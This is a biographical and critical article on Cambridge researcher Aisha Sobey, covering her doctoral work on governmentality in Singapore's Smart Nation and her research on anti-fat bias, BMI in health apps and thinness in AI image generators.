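# Aisha Sobey: career and research on AI, body norms and exclusion

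## Education, appointments and present role

Aisha Sobey is a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies how digital systems define a normal person and whom that definition excludes. She is a research associate at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence. Her recent work is mainly about body size, particularly how health technology and AI image generators treat fat people. Sobey uses "fat" as a neutral description, like "tall". She previously wrote a doctorate on Smart Nation, a programme Singapore began in 2014 to build digital technology into government, the economy and daily life.

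Exclusion is a central idea in Sobey's work. She is mostly interested in people who already use a system, or whom a system already assesses, and who fall outside its standards. Her work seldom starts from lack of access, as research on digital exclusion often does when it looks at people with no internet connection, no device, or little skill in using one. In *Obliged smart freedom*, a post introducing her article of the same name, Sobey (2023) gave Singapore's "really high technological penetration" as one reason for studying the country. Lack of access was therefore unlikely to be the main problem for the residents she studied.

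The same kind of exclusion occurs on social media. *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility* (2024), a paper on fat people's experiences in online communities, describes an August 2020 campaign over how Instagram handled photographs of Black, fat women, especially those of the model Nyome Nicholas Williams. Instagram often flagged these photographs as breaches of its nudity policy. The women had accounts and used them, but were excluded by how the platform's moderation treated their bodies.

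### Terms from her field

Much of Sobey's recent work is in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how designers should build systems for them. SIGCHI, an association of HCI researchers and practitioners, includes psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists and software engineers. This range of disciplines helps explain how Sobey, who has degrees in politics and architecture, came to publish in the field.

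Anti-fat bias means negative attitudes to larger bodies and the unequal treatment that follows from them. In *AI Needs Fat Liberation! with Aisha Sobey*, an episode of the feminism and technology podcast The Good Robot, Sobey described it as a feature of institutions as well as individuals. An organisation might respond to individual prejudice by retraining or disciplining the staff concerned, but institutional bias can be built into a threshold, a dataset or a moderation rule, and can disadvantage fat people even if nobody who works on the system dislikes them.

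Fat liberation is a movement that opposes discrimination against fat people and rejects weight loss as a condition of fair treatment. On the podcast The Good Robot, Sobey presents its ideas as a guide for designing technology. The episode's reading list includes her own papers and related work such as Sabrina Strings's book on the racial origins of fat phobia and Deborah Lupton's sociology of self-tracking.

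The last term, "normate", comes from disability studies and refers to the kind of body that a society treats as standard, which need not be the most common kind. Sobey applies it to AI in *The thinness of GenAI*, her 2025 study of nine image generators. None of them produced fat or disabled people unless the request called for larger bodies.

Few HCI researchers had worked on these questions when Sobey began studying them. *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility* cites her 2024 conference paper as one of several recent calls for research centred on fat people's lived experience, and adds that recognition of fat people as a marginalised group is still rare.

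### Education

Sobey took a BA in politics, philosophy and economics (PPE) at Queen's University Belfast. She won the university's PPE prize for the highest-achieving student in both 2014 and 2016, according to her Cambridge Advance Online profile, *Dr Aisha Sobey*.

She came to Cambridge in 2017, according to *Aisha Sobey*, a page on the local history website Capturing Cambridge. She took an MPhil in international relations and politics there, for which she studied US power in the age of the internet. Her profiles do not date the MPhil, but it would fit between her arrival and the doctoral scholarship she received in 2018.

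She moved to the Department of Architecture for her doctorate, but the change was modest because she studied the city as a place full of digital systems. Cambridge Advance Online gives the field of her PhD as "Sociotechnical Smart Cities", meaning that the research studies technology and the people around it together. A profile from her student years, University of Cambridge's *Aisha Sobey*, places her work under urban wellbeing. It records her concern that, despite the attention to wellbeing during the pandemic, there had been almost no systematic study of how living in a digital environment affects it. The emphasis later shifted, and Jesus College's *Aisha Sobey*, written after she had finished, describes the thesis as a study of the control embedded in the Smart Nation.

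Sobey was the first Lee Kuan Yew scholar at Fitzwilliam College, according to Desirable Digitalisation's *Aisha Sobey*. Her award was called the Kuok Family – Lee Kuan Yew PhD Scholarship. Lee, Singapore's first prime minister, studied law at Fitzwilliam, and a fund in his honour dates from 2016, according to Fitzwilliam College's *ST Telemedia Lee Kuan Yew Undergraduate Scholarship* (2024). By 2020–21 Sobey was one of four holders whose awards the college renewed, as Fitzwilliam College's *Academic Awards and Prizes* shows.

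During her doctorate, Sobey also held a Digital X Scholarship with the Norman Foster Foundation in 2019. Jesus College lists College Senior Scholarships from Fitzwilliam in 2020 and 2021 as well. Fitzwilliam awards these to top-performing PhD students, and its list for 2020–21 has about 80 names.

Her public profiles do not give the title of her thesis, her supervisor, the year of her doctorate or the date she joined CFI.

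### CFI and Desirable Digitisation

CFI opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. Stephen Hawking said at the launch that AI was "likely to be either the best or worst thing ever". According to the Centre for Science and Policy, another Cambridge body, CFI aims to build a community of researchers from many disciplines, with links to technologists and policymakers, so that people can make the best of AI over the coming decades. CFI's staff include philosophers, historians, literary scholars and machine learning specialists.

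The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) has worked with partners outside Cambridge from the beginning. The Centre for Science and Policy names the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* omits the Oxford Martin School. CFI is part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, where Sobey has several of her duties.

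Her post belongs to a CFI project called "Desirable Digitalisation: Rethinking AI for Just and Sustainable Futures", a joint programme of the universities of Cambridge and Bonn. Stephen Cave of CFI and the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel lead it, and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds it, according to the project's *About* page. The five-year programme held its formal kick-off in Bonn on 23 September 2022, according to Desirable Digitalisation. Counting from that date, it would end in September 2027.

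The project began while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which has since become law. The Act was to require assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights and values, and the researchers set out to study the questions this would raise. *Desirable Digitisation*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives racial bias in healthcare algorithms as one example of harm. Sobey's interest in whom a system treats as normal fits this remit well, since a rights assessment should identify harms such as unequal treatment.

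The Mercator grant also supports work beyond Sobey's studies of body size. It helped pay for both *The thinness of GenAI* and *AI Companions for Health and Mental Wellbeing*, a policy report she wrote with her CFI colleague Tomasz Hollanek. The report came out of a workshop at Jesus College in August 2024, where more than fifty researchers, technologists and healthcare professionals discussed conversational AI that offers company or emotional support. Participants saw some promise in it for people with little access to mental health care, but worried that it could manipulate users or make them dependent, and so worsen the loneliness it is supposed to relieve.

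### Posts and duties

Sobey's job title at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) has changed. An older CFI staff page, which still describes her doctorate in the present tense, lists her as a research programmes coordinator and research fellow. Cambridge Advance Online, which lists her roles up to 2026, and the University of Cambridge profile *Aisha Sobey* both describe her as a research associate. British universities use both "research fellow" and "research associate" for postdoctoral researchers, so the new title does not by itself indicate a change in seniority. There is no sign of a further change of post as of December 2026.

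Research is the main part of Sobey's job. *Aisha Sobey*, a speaker profile for the German digital culture festival re:publica, describes her subject as how AI systems treat the "non-normative body", meaning any body that departs from the assumed standard. She concentrates on the fat body and on how anti-fatness combines with other forms of oppression. Her methods are mostly qualitative: interviews, online surveys and close analysis of images. She published two book chapters in 2026, one with M. Ivanova on AI healthcare apps and one on generative AI and the non-normative body.

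She also runs the ethical review process at the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which involves considering the privacy and sensitivity of the data researchers plan to use, including social media posts and the data used to train algorithms. This overlaps with her own research, which includes the ethics of the data behind AI-generated images. Since 2023 she has been one of the university's Data Champions and has chaired the institute's Wellbeing, Inclusion, Diversity and Equity Committee.

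She teaches on similar topics. In 2025 and 2026 she led a course called "Being Human in the Age of AI: Inclusion, Accessibility and Equity" on the Pembroke summer programme. She has also mentored on another summer school and written materials to help students think critically about social media and wellbeing. In 2025 and 2026 she chaired the community track at BritCHI, a British conference on human-computer interaction.

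One of her roles has little to do with AI: she is curator of works of art at Jesus College.

In 2025 Sobey received an Emerging Scholar Award from the Common Ground research network on technology, knowledge and society. Common Ground runs several such networks, each with its own conference and journals. In its Aging & Social Change Research Network, the award brings free conference registration, membership and formal recognition at the event, according to that network's *Emerging Scholar Awards*. If Sobey's award came on the same terms, it recognised early-career standing and was not a research grant.

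Sobey has described her hopes for the work more in terms of disability than body size. She told Capturing Cambridge that she wanted to contribute to "tech research that will be able to support people with disabilities". According to the same profile, she is also interested in how the design of digital spaces can make people feel inferior, and in what the alternatives might be.

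## Doctoral research on Singapore's Smart Nation

Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, launched Smart Nation on 24 November 2014. He wanted technology to help people live "meaningful and fulfilled lives" and connect with one another "more easily and intensely" (*Smart Nation Launch*, 2014). Singapore already had online tax filing and shared hospital records, and 85% of its people had smartphones, but each government department ran its own projects. Lee announced a programme office inside the Prime Minister's Office to bring these projects together. The plans included sensors in public housing flats that would alert family or neighbours if an elderly resident's routine changed, and a three-dimensional map of the country for tasks such as predicting floods.

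Sobey chose Singapore partly for the social side of this promise. The country had made quality of life and deeper social connection a national goal, and she noted that few researchers had asked the inhabitants of smart cities what living there was like. *Conducting the Smart Way of Life*, her first paper on the subject, also gives Singapore's investment in technology and its position as a city state as reasons for the choice.

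While wellbeing was still her main theme, Sobey hoped to find ways to engineer the smart environment to serve its inhabitants, according to her student profile for ThinkLab, a Cambridge programme. *Smart Urbanism and mental health in Singapore*, from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, outlines a project on the same theme. It describes how a smart city might harm mental health: sensors collect large amounts of data, officials or software use the data to make decisions that residents cannot inspect, and residents come to feel powerless. Sobey's papers of 2021 and 2023 are mainly about control, which comes earlier in that sequence. They examine what kind of life the government expects people to lead in a smart city and how it gets them to want it.

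### Governmentality and obliged freedom

Both papers use governmentality, an idea the French philosopher Michel Foucault developed in the 1970s. He described it as the "conduct of conduct", meaning that those in power steer people by shaping what they expect of themselves. For example, a government could run a campaign to persuade people that any competent adult files taxes online. People who accept that message need little policing, whereas a fine for missing a tax deadline works by threat.

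Sobey contrasts governmentality with Foucault's better-known work on discipline, which he based on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Critics of smart cities often focus on this kind of surveillance. Governmentality concerns things people do willingly, such as taking a course or downloading an app.

Sobey is interested in neoliberal governmentality. *Governmentality, subjectivity, and the neoliberal form of life* explains that, for Foucault, neoliberalism means modelling political power on the principles of a market economy. The ideal citizen is then "homo economicus", someone who treats life like a small business and keeps investing in their own skills.

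The sociologist Nikolas Rose developed this into the idea of obliged freedom, in which a government offers people freedom within an approved range and expects them to use it actively. Sobey illustrates this with the way the unemployed become "jobseekers", a word that turns their situation into a task, so that a person who is not visibly seeking a job is failing at it. In the Smart Nation, residents can choose which digital skills to learn or which services to use, but taking no part is harder to present as an acceptable choice. Lee's launch speech fits this pattern, as he said the programme would succeed only if "everybody" was "active, engaged, excited".

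Rose (2017) questioned how well the idea describes more recent politics, suggesting in *Still 'like birds on the wire'* that the populist movements then growing in the United States and Europe might be urging people to seek security more than freedom. He was not writing about Singapore, but the country's national story has long included a struggle for survival, so a study of the Smart Nation could reasonably look for appeals to both security and freedom.

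### The language of the 2018 plans

Sobey's first paper came out on 29 July 2021 in *Human Behavior, Performance, and Built Environments*, the fifth volume of the architecture journal *Prometheus*. She analysed three plans, totalling 131 pages, that the Singapore government published in 2018 on the digital economy, digital government and a digitally ready society. She used the program AntConc to find words that tended to occur together, and labelled passages by hand in another program, NVivo. She drew her categories from the texts themselves, Foucault's theory and earlier research.

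Leaving aside function words such as "the", the words most strongly tied to "Singaporean" or "Singaporeans" were "digital", with a T-score of 4.3, and "skills", with 2.9. A T-score expresses how confident a researcher can be that two words occur together for some reason other than chance. The usual formula is:

T = (O − E) / √O

O is the number of times the two words occur near each other, and E is the number expected if the words were distributed at random. Researchers often treat a score above about 2 as worth attention, and both of Sobey's scores are higher.

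The result for "digital" calls for caution. According to Sketch Engine's *T-score*, very frequent word pairs tend to reach a high T-score even when the link between them is not significant, and "digital" is bound to be frequent in plans for a digital economy and a digital government. "Skills" is perhaps the more interesting result, because residents have to acquire skills.

The other reason is that it is unclear how Sobey calculated the score. She cites Joss, Cook and Dayot (2017), in *Smart Cities*, for the method. They counted the words within five words of "citizen" in 272 pages of British smart city standards. They report a score of 4.4 for "digital", which occurred near "citizen" only four times. Under the usual formula, a pair that occurs four times cannot score above 2, so their figures appear to come from a different calculation. If Sobey used the usual formula, "digital" must have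 occurred near "Singaporean(s)" at least 19 times, but if she followed Joss and colleagues exactly, it may have occurred much less often.

Sobey's argument relies more on the hand coding. She concluded that the plans present three claims as settled truths: technological development is inherently positive, government and business must work in partnership, and the Smart Nation is a national imperative.

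Her evidence is clearest for the national imperative. In the economy plan, the government warned that the world was changing and "unless we change with it, we will fall behind", and that "each of us must take action". Sobey argues that this use of "we" and "us" makes the state's programme each resident's duty, a process she calls responsibilisation. The wording also draws on familiar national stories about progress, survival and merit, which may make the message easier for Singaporeans to accept. The society plan, the *Digital Readiness Blueprint* from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), for example, profiles a 73-year-old retired teacher who "heeded the call by the Government to embrace technology" and signed up for smartphone classes because he did not want to be left behind.

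Sobey describes partnership as circular: the government wants individuals to build digital businesses, gives those businesses resources, and then relies on them to help other Singaporeans acquire digital skills. The membership of the group behind the *Digital Readiness Blueprint* supports her reading, since it included the heads of Google, Facebook and Microsoft in Singapore alongside senior civil servants and charity leaders.

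Her claim that the plans treat technology as inherently positive needs some qualification, because the same blueprint lists cyberbullying and social isolation among the harms to guard against and has a section on false information online. But its main answer to false information is to teach individuals to recognise it, which is again responsibilisation. The government has since become more open about the risks. MDDI's *The Smart Nation vision*, which describes the programme's 2024 version, names challenges to individual wellbeing and social harmony.

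Sobey also wrote that the plans did not consider questions of privacy. This is too strong if privacy includes keeping data safe, because the Singapore Government's *Digital Government Blueprint (Summary)* (2018) promises to protect citizens' data and to build systems against cyber threats. Her criticism is fair on the narrower point of how much data the government itself should collect and what it may do with it, since those promises only concern outsiders who might steal the data.

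Some of the best evidence for obliged freedom is in passages Sobey did not quote. The *Digital Readiness Blueprint* accepts that some people "cannot, or will not, keep up with technology" and says that non-digital options must remain for the time being, but adds that in the long term they might become "an impediment to widespread adoption". On this view, a resident who prefers a counter and a paper form is a temporary exception. The Singapore Government's *Digital Government Blueprint* (2018) uses gentler language and promises to keep engaging citizens face to face.

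The government aimed for citizens to complete 90–95% of transactions digitally from start to finish by 2023, but excluded cases with a valid reason, such as elderly or disabled people who could not use digital tools. This spares those people from being pushed online to meet the target, but it also means the government could report success without having built anything they could use.

In the paper, Sobey observed that machine learning also works with norms, because somebody chooses a normal range of values, perhaps arbitrarily, and the system acts when something begins to deviate from it. The people who choose the range usually present it as neutral. The sensors in elderly residents' flats, for example, must have some standard of an ordinary day before they can detect an unusual one. Sobey did not test the idea on an actual system in this study, but it became central to her thesis, which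 asked what machine learning and AI in the city privilege and marginalise, according to Jesus College, Cambridge.

### What residents can add

Government plans describe what officials want people to do, but not whether people do it or how they feel about it. Sobey said in 2021 that the next step was to understand how these conditions affected residents' quality of life. Her 2023 article in *Urban Studies*, "Obliged smart freedom", began to examine this. She used three key government documents, an online survey of 255 Singaporean residents and interviews with nine key informants (people with special knowledge of the subject). She compared the government's message with residents' experience, using a framework based on Rose's ideas of economic maximisation, self-responsibility and autonomy.

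Sobey found that Singapore's digital environment has the "potential" to produce a compliant population by obliging people to be free in an approved way. This freedom is economic and focused on productivity, and it works by shaping what people want. She states this conclusion in general terms in her abstract and introductory post, without survey figures.

"Potential" is a careful word, since it requires only that the means of control exist and could plausibly work. To show that they do work, a researcher would need evidence that behaviour changed, for instance that residents who had absorbed more of the government's message were more likely to give up offline services they preferred.

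Even that might not settle the matter, because obliged freedom is hard to tell apart from ordinary preference. The retired teacher in the *Digital Readiness Blueprint* now shares photographs with friends and family every day and seems to enjoy it. A sceptic would say that he found something useful. Rose's theory can also explain his enjoyment, since it holds that this kind of government works through people's desires. A survey answer such as "I like using these services" would fit both explanations. Interviews could help more, because a researcher can ask people what they think would happen if they stopped.

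The sample of 255 respondents is another limitation. A perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Researchers in another survey asked 1,500 residents about trust in smart cities and described their sample as broadly representative, according to The Diplomat's *Singapore's 'Smart' Tech Policies Require Public Trust* (2024). A random sample of that size would have a margin of about two and a half points.

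Who answered the survey may matter more than how many did. An online survey misses people who are not online, and in 2016 about 9% of households in Singapore had no internet access. It also tends to under-represent people who find digital services difficult, whose views are especially relevant to a study of pressure to use them. In *Critical perspectives on the smart city*, Chib, Alvarez and Todorovic (2023) found that elderly residents thought Smart Nation technology deepened existing divides. If Sobey's sample included few people from these groups, it may have made residents look closer to the government's ideal than they are.

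*Making space for the future*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, is an ethnography of residents' daily lives in two Smart Nation smart home projects. Residents sometimes went along with the planners' vision and sometimes reworked it, and they disrupted the flow of data about themselves in small, everyday ways. Refusal was easier for some residents than for others, and the thesis examines what that meant for racial minorities, queer residents and non-citizens. These findings give a further reason to doubt that official messages produce compliance, but they support Sobey's wider concern with exclusion.

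In the 2021 paper, Sobey acknowledged that she presumed official publications represent what the government thinks. She also acknowledged that her framework assumes that economic ideas such as homo economicus are the most important things to study, and so concentrates on evidence that fits them. This is a serious limitation because she concludes that the plans follow "clear neoliberal logic". Somebody who read the same 131 pages with a theory of the welfare state in mind would probably have made more of the subsidised computers for poor families and the training for older people. Sobey worked alone, whereas Joss and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by having one researcher generate the data, a second check and interpret it, and a third review the work.

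Other scholars have reached similar conclusions about the Smart Nation from different material. In *The ideological alignment of smart urbanism in Singapore*, Kong and Woods (2018) described a tension between efficiency and control, and a spread of social and political responsibility beyond the state. In *Smart subjects for a Smart Nation*, Ho (2017) examined smart homes and the movement to teach people to code. Like Sobey, Ho treated Singapore as a "neoliberal-developmental" state, which uses markets as a tool of national development. He went further than she did, arguing that the state's approach limits the benefits of these projects and helps consolidate authoritarian rule.

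Ho's agreement with Sobey gives her reading some support, but less than it would if their theories had been less similar to begin with. Sobey's claim is more cautious than Ho's, and she added a survey of residents to a debate that Ho had approached through two case studies. Ho wanted planners to replace their faith in technological solutions with a more human-centred understanding of urban problems, while Sobey called for studies of each smart city in its own context, particularly outside the West, before governments build more.

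## Body size in technology design and health tracking

Sobey addressed the neglect of body size in human-computer interaction (HCI) in "Conceptualising Fatness in HCI: A Call for Fat Liberation", a paper for CHI 2024, the field's main conference. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the paper came out on 11 May 2024 and she presented it asynchronously. She had found the same neglect in design justice, which concerns who benefits from a design and who is harmed by it.

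For the paper, Sobey searched research repositories for HCI work involving body weight. She told The Good Robot in November 2025 that she had found over 600 studies, and that only a handful did not aim to make bodies smaller. A small counting error would not change that picture, but the choice of search terms could. A search for "obesity", for example, would mostly find studies by researchers who already regard weight as a medical problem. The count also reflects only what researchers were trying to do and does not measure whether their tools helped or harmed users.

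Because of this imbalance, Sobey used the podcast to ask designers for health information that does not centre on weight and avatars that do not present thinness as good. She cited Nintendo's exercise game Wii Fit, in which a player's avatar became thinner as the player lost weight. She also wants companies to collect as little data as possible and avoid making people dependent on their products. This would be hard for a business that earns money from subscriptions or data, and Sobey acknowledges that somebody would have to fund the alternative.

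### Where fat liberation came from

Fat liberation grew out of the US women's movement. In the early 1970s its organisers were mainly white, queer women, according to *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility*. They met in small groups to compare experiences of dieting, doctors, employers and narrow cinema seats, and concluded that society needed to change more than their bodies did. In 1973 Judy Freespirit and Aldebaran, of the group Fat Underground, published *The Fat Liberation Manifesto*.

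Colleen Christensen Nutrition's *Untangling Internalized Weight Bias Workbook 2* (2022) reprints the manifesto's demand for equal rights for fat people in employment, education, public facilities and health services. It also reprints the manifesto's description of the "reducing" industries as "special enemies", including diet clubs, diet doctors, surgery, drugs and "gadgetry". Sobey's objection to weight-loss technology therefore has a precedent in the movement's founding document.

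Fat liberation differs from body positivity, which is about how people feel about their bodies. A body-positive message might encourage a fat woman to feel confident in a dress, whereas a fat liberationist would ask why so few shops sell one in her size. It also differs from Health at Every Size, a set of principles for clinicians, because fat liberationists hold that nobody should have to pursue health to earn fair treatment. That principle does not depend on any medical finding, but the manifesto also makes medical claims, including that over 99% of weight-loss programmes fail within five years. Sobey's second 2024 paper relies on claims of this kind.

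### BMI as an algorithm

*The Harmful Fetishisation of Reductive Personal Tracking Metrics in Digital Systems* (Sobey and Carter, 2024) examines the body mass index (BMI) in health apps and wearable devices. Sobey and Laura Carter, an independent researcher, had the idea for it at an event run by BRAID, a British programme on responsible AI. Carter presented the paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024.

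Sobey and Carter begin with the Quantified Self movement, which the journalist Gary Wolf founded in 2007 to promote "self-knowledge through numbers". They argue that self-tracking encourages people to see what they call a "body problem", such as poor sleep, wrinkles or a slow running time, as something they can solve with enough data, so anyone who does not solve it appears to have failed. The argument extends Sobey's earlier work on obliged freedom from the city to the body. Users can often change a target in an app, but the apps are still designed on the assumption that a healthy person has a target.

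They call a simple number a "reductive measure" when it carries more social value than it deserves as a measurement, and BMI is their main example. Its history dates back to 1832 and the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who studied how measurements spread around a population's average. He treated the average man as an ideal but did not think his index should apply to individuals. Francis Galton later popularised ranking individuals in this way to support eugenics. American insurers used weight to set premiums, and each chose its own thresholds until the 1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted BMI as an international measure in 1995.

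Sobey and Carter say that the WHO lowered its thresholds that year against expert advice, and that the drug companies Abbott and Roche were involved. They cite a 2006 *BMJ* report on drug company funding of an obesity task force linked to the WHO. Such funding is a conflict of interest, but it does not establish that the companies chose the thresholds.

The paper's main step is to treat BMI as an algorithm. It takes two inputs, weight and height, and produces two outputs, a number and a label:

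BMI = weight in kilograms / (height in metres)²

For white adults, the NHS labels a BMI below 18.5 underweight, 18.5 to 24.9 healthy, 25 to 29.9 overweight, and 30 or more obese. Someone who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 76 kg has a BMI of 24.8, which is "healthy". At 77 kg their BMI is 25.1, which is "overweight", and the label stays the same up to about 91 kg. Many people's weight varies by a kilogram in a day, so an app could give the same person different labels at breakfast and at dinner.

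These labels also matter outside apps. Sobey and Carter cite research from countries including the United States, Canada and New Zealand on health services that required patients to lose weight before receiving other treatment, such as fertility services or gender-affirming care.

### Where the bias enters

Sobey and Carter then apply a scheme from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), by Mehrabi and colleagues. The scheme describes a loop in which data shape an algorithm, its output affects users, and users' behaviour produces new data. Bias can enter at each step, and Sobey and Carter find eight forms of it in BMI.

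Five of them enter between the data and the algorithm:

- Aggregation bias means drawing conclusions about one person from the pattern in a whole population.
- Representation bias comes from using an unrepresentative sample. Quetelet's data came from Belgium and Scotland, but health services apply BMI worldwide.
- Measurement bias means choosing a convenient figure over a better one, such as blood pressure or quality of life.
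- Omitted variable bias means leaving out something important, such as cardiovascular fitness.
- The longitudinal data fallacy means comparing different people at one time and treating the result as if it showed what happens when one person changes. Even if people with a BMI of 32 die earlier than people with a BMI of 24, it does not follow that someone who moves from 32 to 24 will live longer.

Two more biases arise between the algorithm and the user. Sobey and Carter use "algorithmic bias" for the way the labels separate people whose actual risks may be the same, so that one is told they are fine and the other that they need to act. Evaluation bias means judging people by an unsuitable standard, here using BMI to judge health.

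The last is historical bias, which enters between the user and the data when designers carry an old measure with known problems into a new product. Sobey and Carter point out that BMI remains important even in HCI work that criticises turning health into data.

The scheme fits BMI imperfectly. Mehrabi and colleagues were writing about systems that learn from data, but BMI is a fixed formula. Only its thresholds have changed, for reasons that Sobey and Carter say had nothing to do with apps, so the case for the user-to-data part of the loop is weak. Several of the eight biases also overlap and should not count as separate faults, since aggregation, measurement, omitted variable and evaluation bias are all versions of the objection that BMI is a poor guide to one person's health.

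The evidence for representation bias is weaker than it looks. The best-known Scottish data were the chest sizes of 5,738 soldiers, which do not show how weight relates to height. The NHS also uses different thresholds for different ethnic groups, which partly answers the complaint that one standard is applied to everyone. The longitudinal data fallacy is the most useful item on the list because it identifies a real error in reasoning and the evidence that would correct it, namely studies that follow people whose weight changes.

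### How well the medical claims hold up

The paper's three medical claims differ greatly in strength. Most doctors would now accept the first, that BMI is a crude measure for individuals. The American Medical Association acknowledged the limits of BMI in 2023. In January 2025 a commission of *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, led by Francesco Rubino, recommended using BMI to estimate risk in populations or to screen people, but not to measure an individual's health. It advised doctors to confirm excess fat with another measure, such as waist size, and to diagnose "clinical obesity" only when the fat impairs organs or daily life. But the commission regards clinical obesity as a disease that doctors should treat, so it does not support the paper's wider position.

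The second claim is that people in the overweight range die no earlier than people in the normal range. Sobey and Carter cite a 2005 study by Katherine Flegal and colleagues, which found no excess deaths among overweight Americans but also linked obesity to about 112,000 excess deaths a year. They also cite the study as showing that higher BMIs do not cause illness, but it only counted deaths.

Later evidence is less favourable to Sobey and Carter. In 2016 the Global BMI Mortality Collaboration pooled studies from several continents, looking only at people who had never smoked and had no chronic disease when the studies began, and leaving out deaths in the first five years. Smoking and illness can make people thin, so including smokers and people who were already ill may make the normal range look more dangerous than it is. Compared with a BMI of 20 to 25, death rates were about 7% higher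 between 25 and 27.5, 20% higher between 27.5 and 30, and 45% higher between 30 and 35. The exclusions are controversial because they reduced the sample from over 10 million people to about 4 million. Even so, the result supports one of Sobey and Carter's points, because if risk rises gradually, an app that changes its assessment at exactly 25 misrepresents it.

The third claim is the strongest and the least well supported. Sobey and Carter write in the body of the paper that there is "no evidence" that changing an individual's BMI changes their health, citing Paul Campos's 2004 book *The Obesity Myth*. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim that there is "little evidence". Randomised trials are the right way to test this because they compare similar people who did and did not receive treatment, which avoids the longitudinal data fallacy.

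Trials have found benefits for at least two groups, so "no evidence" is wrong at least for them. In DiRECT, a British trial that Michael Lean and colleagues reported in 2018, 46% of people with type 2 diabetes on an intensive weight-loss programme were in remission after a year, against 4% of those receiving usual care. Among people who lost at least 15 kg, the figure was 86%. Diabetes on the Net, in a guide for clinicians, calls weight loss the most effective intervention for improving blood glucose in type 2 diabetes. In the SELECT trial, published in 2023, researchers gave the weight-loss drug semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 people with heart disease who were overweight or obese but did not have diabetes. Of those on the drug, 6.5% had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, against 8.0% of those on the placebo.

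Sobey and Carter could still reasonably reply that semaglutide may protect the heart partly in ways other than weight loss. A later analysis of SELECT attributed only about a third of the benefit to smaller waists. Look AHEAD, a trial of diet and exercise in 5,145 people with type 2 diabetes, produced more weight loss than the control programme but no fewer heart attacks and strokes over almost ten years. These trials also tested supervised treatment, and none tested the effect of a phone telling somebody that they are overweight, which is the practice the paper criticises.

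Some evidence suggests that such feedback can backfire. Sobey and Carter describe a study of activity trackers by Gouveia and colleagues, in which comparison with others led people to exercise more only when their totals were close. People far from the average exercised less. The study was about exercise, not BMI, but an app that shows a very fat user how far they are from "healthy" could have the same effect.

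Attention to weight in a clinic can also lead to deaths. Kost (2024) begins a study of medical fatphobia with the case of Ellen Maud Bennett, who sought help over several years while doctors attributed her symptoms to her size. They eventually found an inoperable cancer, and she died in May 2018. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows how a measure that is useful across a population can mislead a doctor about an individual patient. A doctor could accept the results of DiRECT and still agree with Sobey and Carter on this point.

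They are less careful about the remedy. They write that 15 minutes of training on anti-fat bias can seriously improve outcomes for fat patients, but the trial they cite, by O'Brien and colleagues, was about prejudice among students preparing for health careers. Less prejudice may well lead to better care, though that would need its own study.

Sobey and Carter say they write as fat people whose experiences with BMI, mainly in the NHS in England, have been bad. They did no research with users of health apps, but wanted to do that next, along with research on people classified as underweight by BMI.

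Sobey and Carter end the paper with questions for designers, which are easier to accept than its medical claims. They ask whether fat people's needs have shaped the product, what definition of health it promotes through its numbers, whether it presents change as a process or a goal, and whether users can explore their data without being judged by it. They apply the last question to an app for Abbott's glucose sensors, which shows readings in red and green. The colours may suggest praise or blame, although someone managing diabetes needs to know when a reading is dangerous.

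### AI health apps and insulin pumps

Sobey moved from BMI to health apps more generally in "Critical epistemologies of AI healthcare apps", a chapter she wrote with the philosopher of science Milena Ivanova. It appeared in *The Palgrave Handbook on the Ethics of AI* in 2026, according to Cambridge Advance Online.

Ivanova had written about the subject two years earlier, for the blog of a research project on epistemic injustice in healthcare, which means treating someone unfairly as a source of knowledge, for example by not believing a patient's account of her pain. Ivanova (2024) doubted that an app would help by giving the patient a record to show the doctor, or that the data from such apps would do much for research into conditions such as endometriosis. In her view, progress on endometriosis needs more and better imaging and screening, which begin with doctors believing patients' symptoms.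 Her argument is strongest where disbelief is the obstacle, because a doctor who discounts what a patient says can also discount what she has typed into an app, and weaker where doctors lack information, since a symptom diary could supply some.

Sobey has found similar problems in a device she uses. She has type 1 diabetes and had recently switched from injections to an insulin pump when she spoke to The Good Robot. A sensor measures her glucose and an algorithm adjusts the insulin. During her training, she was told that women whose glucose runs higher at certain times of the month should tell the algorithm. She concluded that the algorithm's default user has either no menstrual cycle or a regular one, and added that about 30% or fewer of people with a uterus have a 28-day cycle.

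This is one user's account of one device, and she did not describe how the algorithm works. A system that responds to live glucose readings will correct for some hormonal changes even if the user doesn't enter them. But her complaint is also about the work required of a person whose body differs from the default, who has to notice the difference, enter it, and then produce what Sobey calls "a nice-looking graph for the doctor". People who cannot or will not do this may receive worse care.

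### A food tracker for people with diabetes

Sobey is also trying to build an alternative tool that supports carbohydrate counting without calorie totals or BMI. The usual advice to people harmed by food tracking is to stop, which does not help the many people with diabetes who need to know how much carbohydrate they eat to work out their insulin dose.

Her colleague on the project appears to be Gemma Gibson, a sociologist who has written a history of the body positivity movement. Sobey has said only that her collaborator works at the University of Sheffield, but a study participant wrote on the Diabetes UK forum about talking for an hour with "Aisha and Gemma". The University of Sheffield page *Dr Gemma Gibson* lists a matching project, funded by the British Academy, on how people with diabetes repurpose food-tracking apps. The grant was £8,474 and ran from September 2024 to November 2025,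 which is enough for interviews and early designs but not for developing and testing a medical app.

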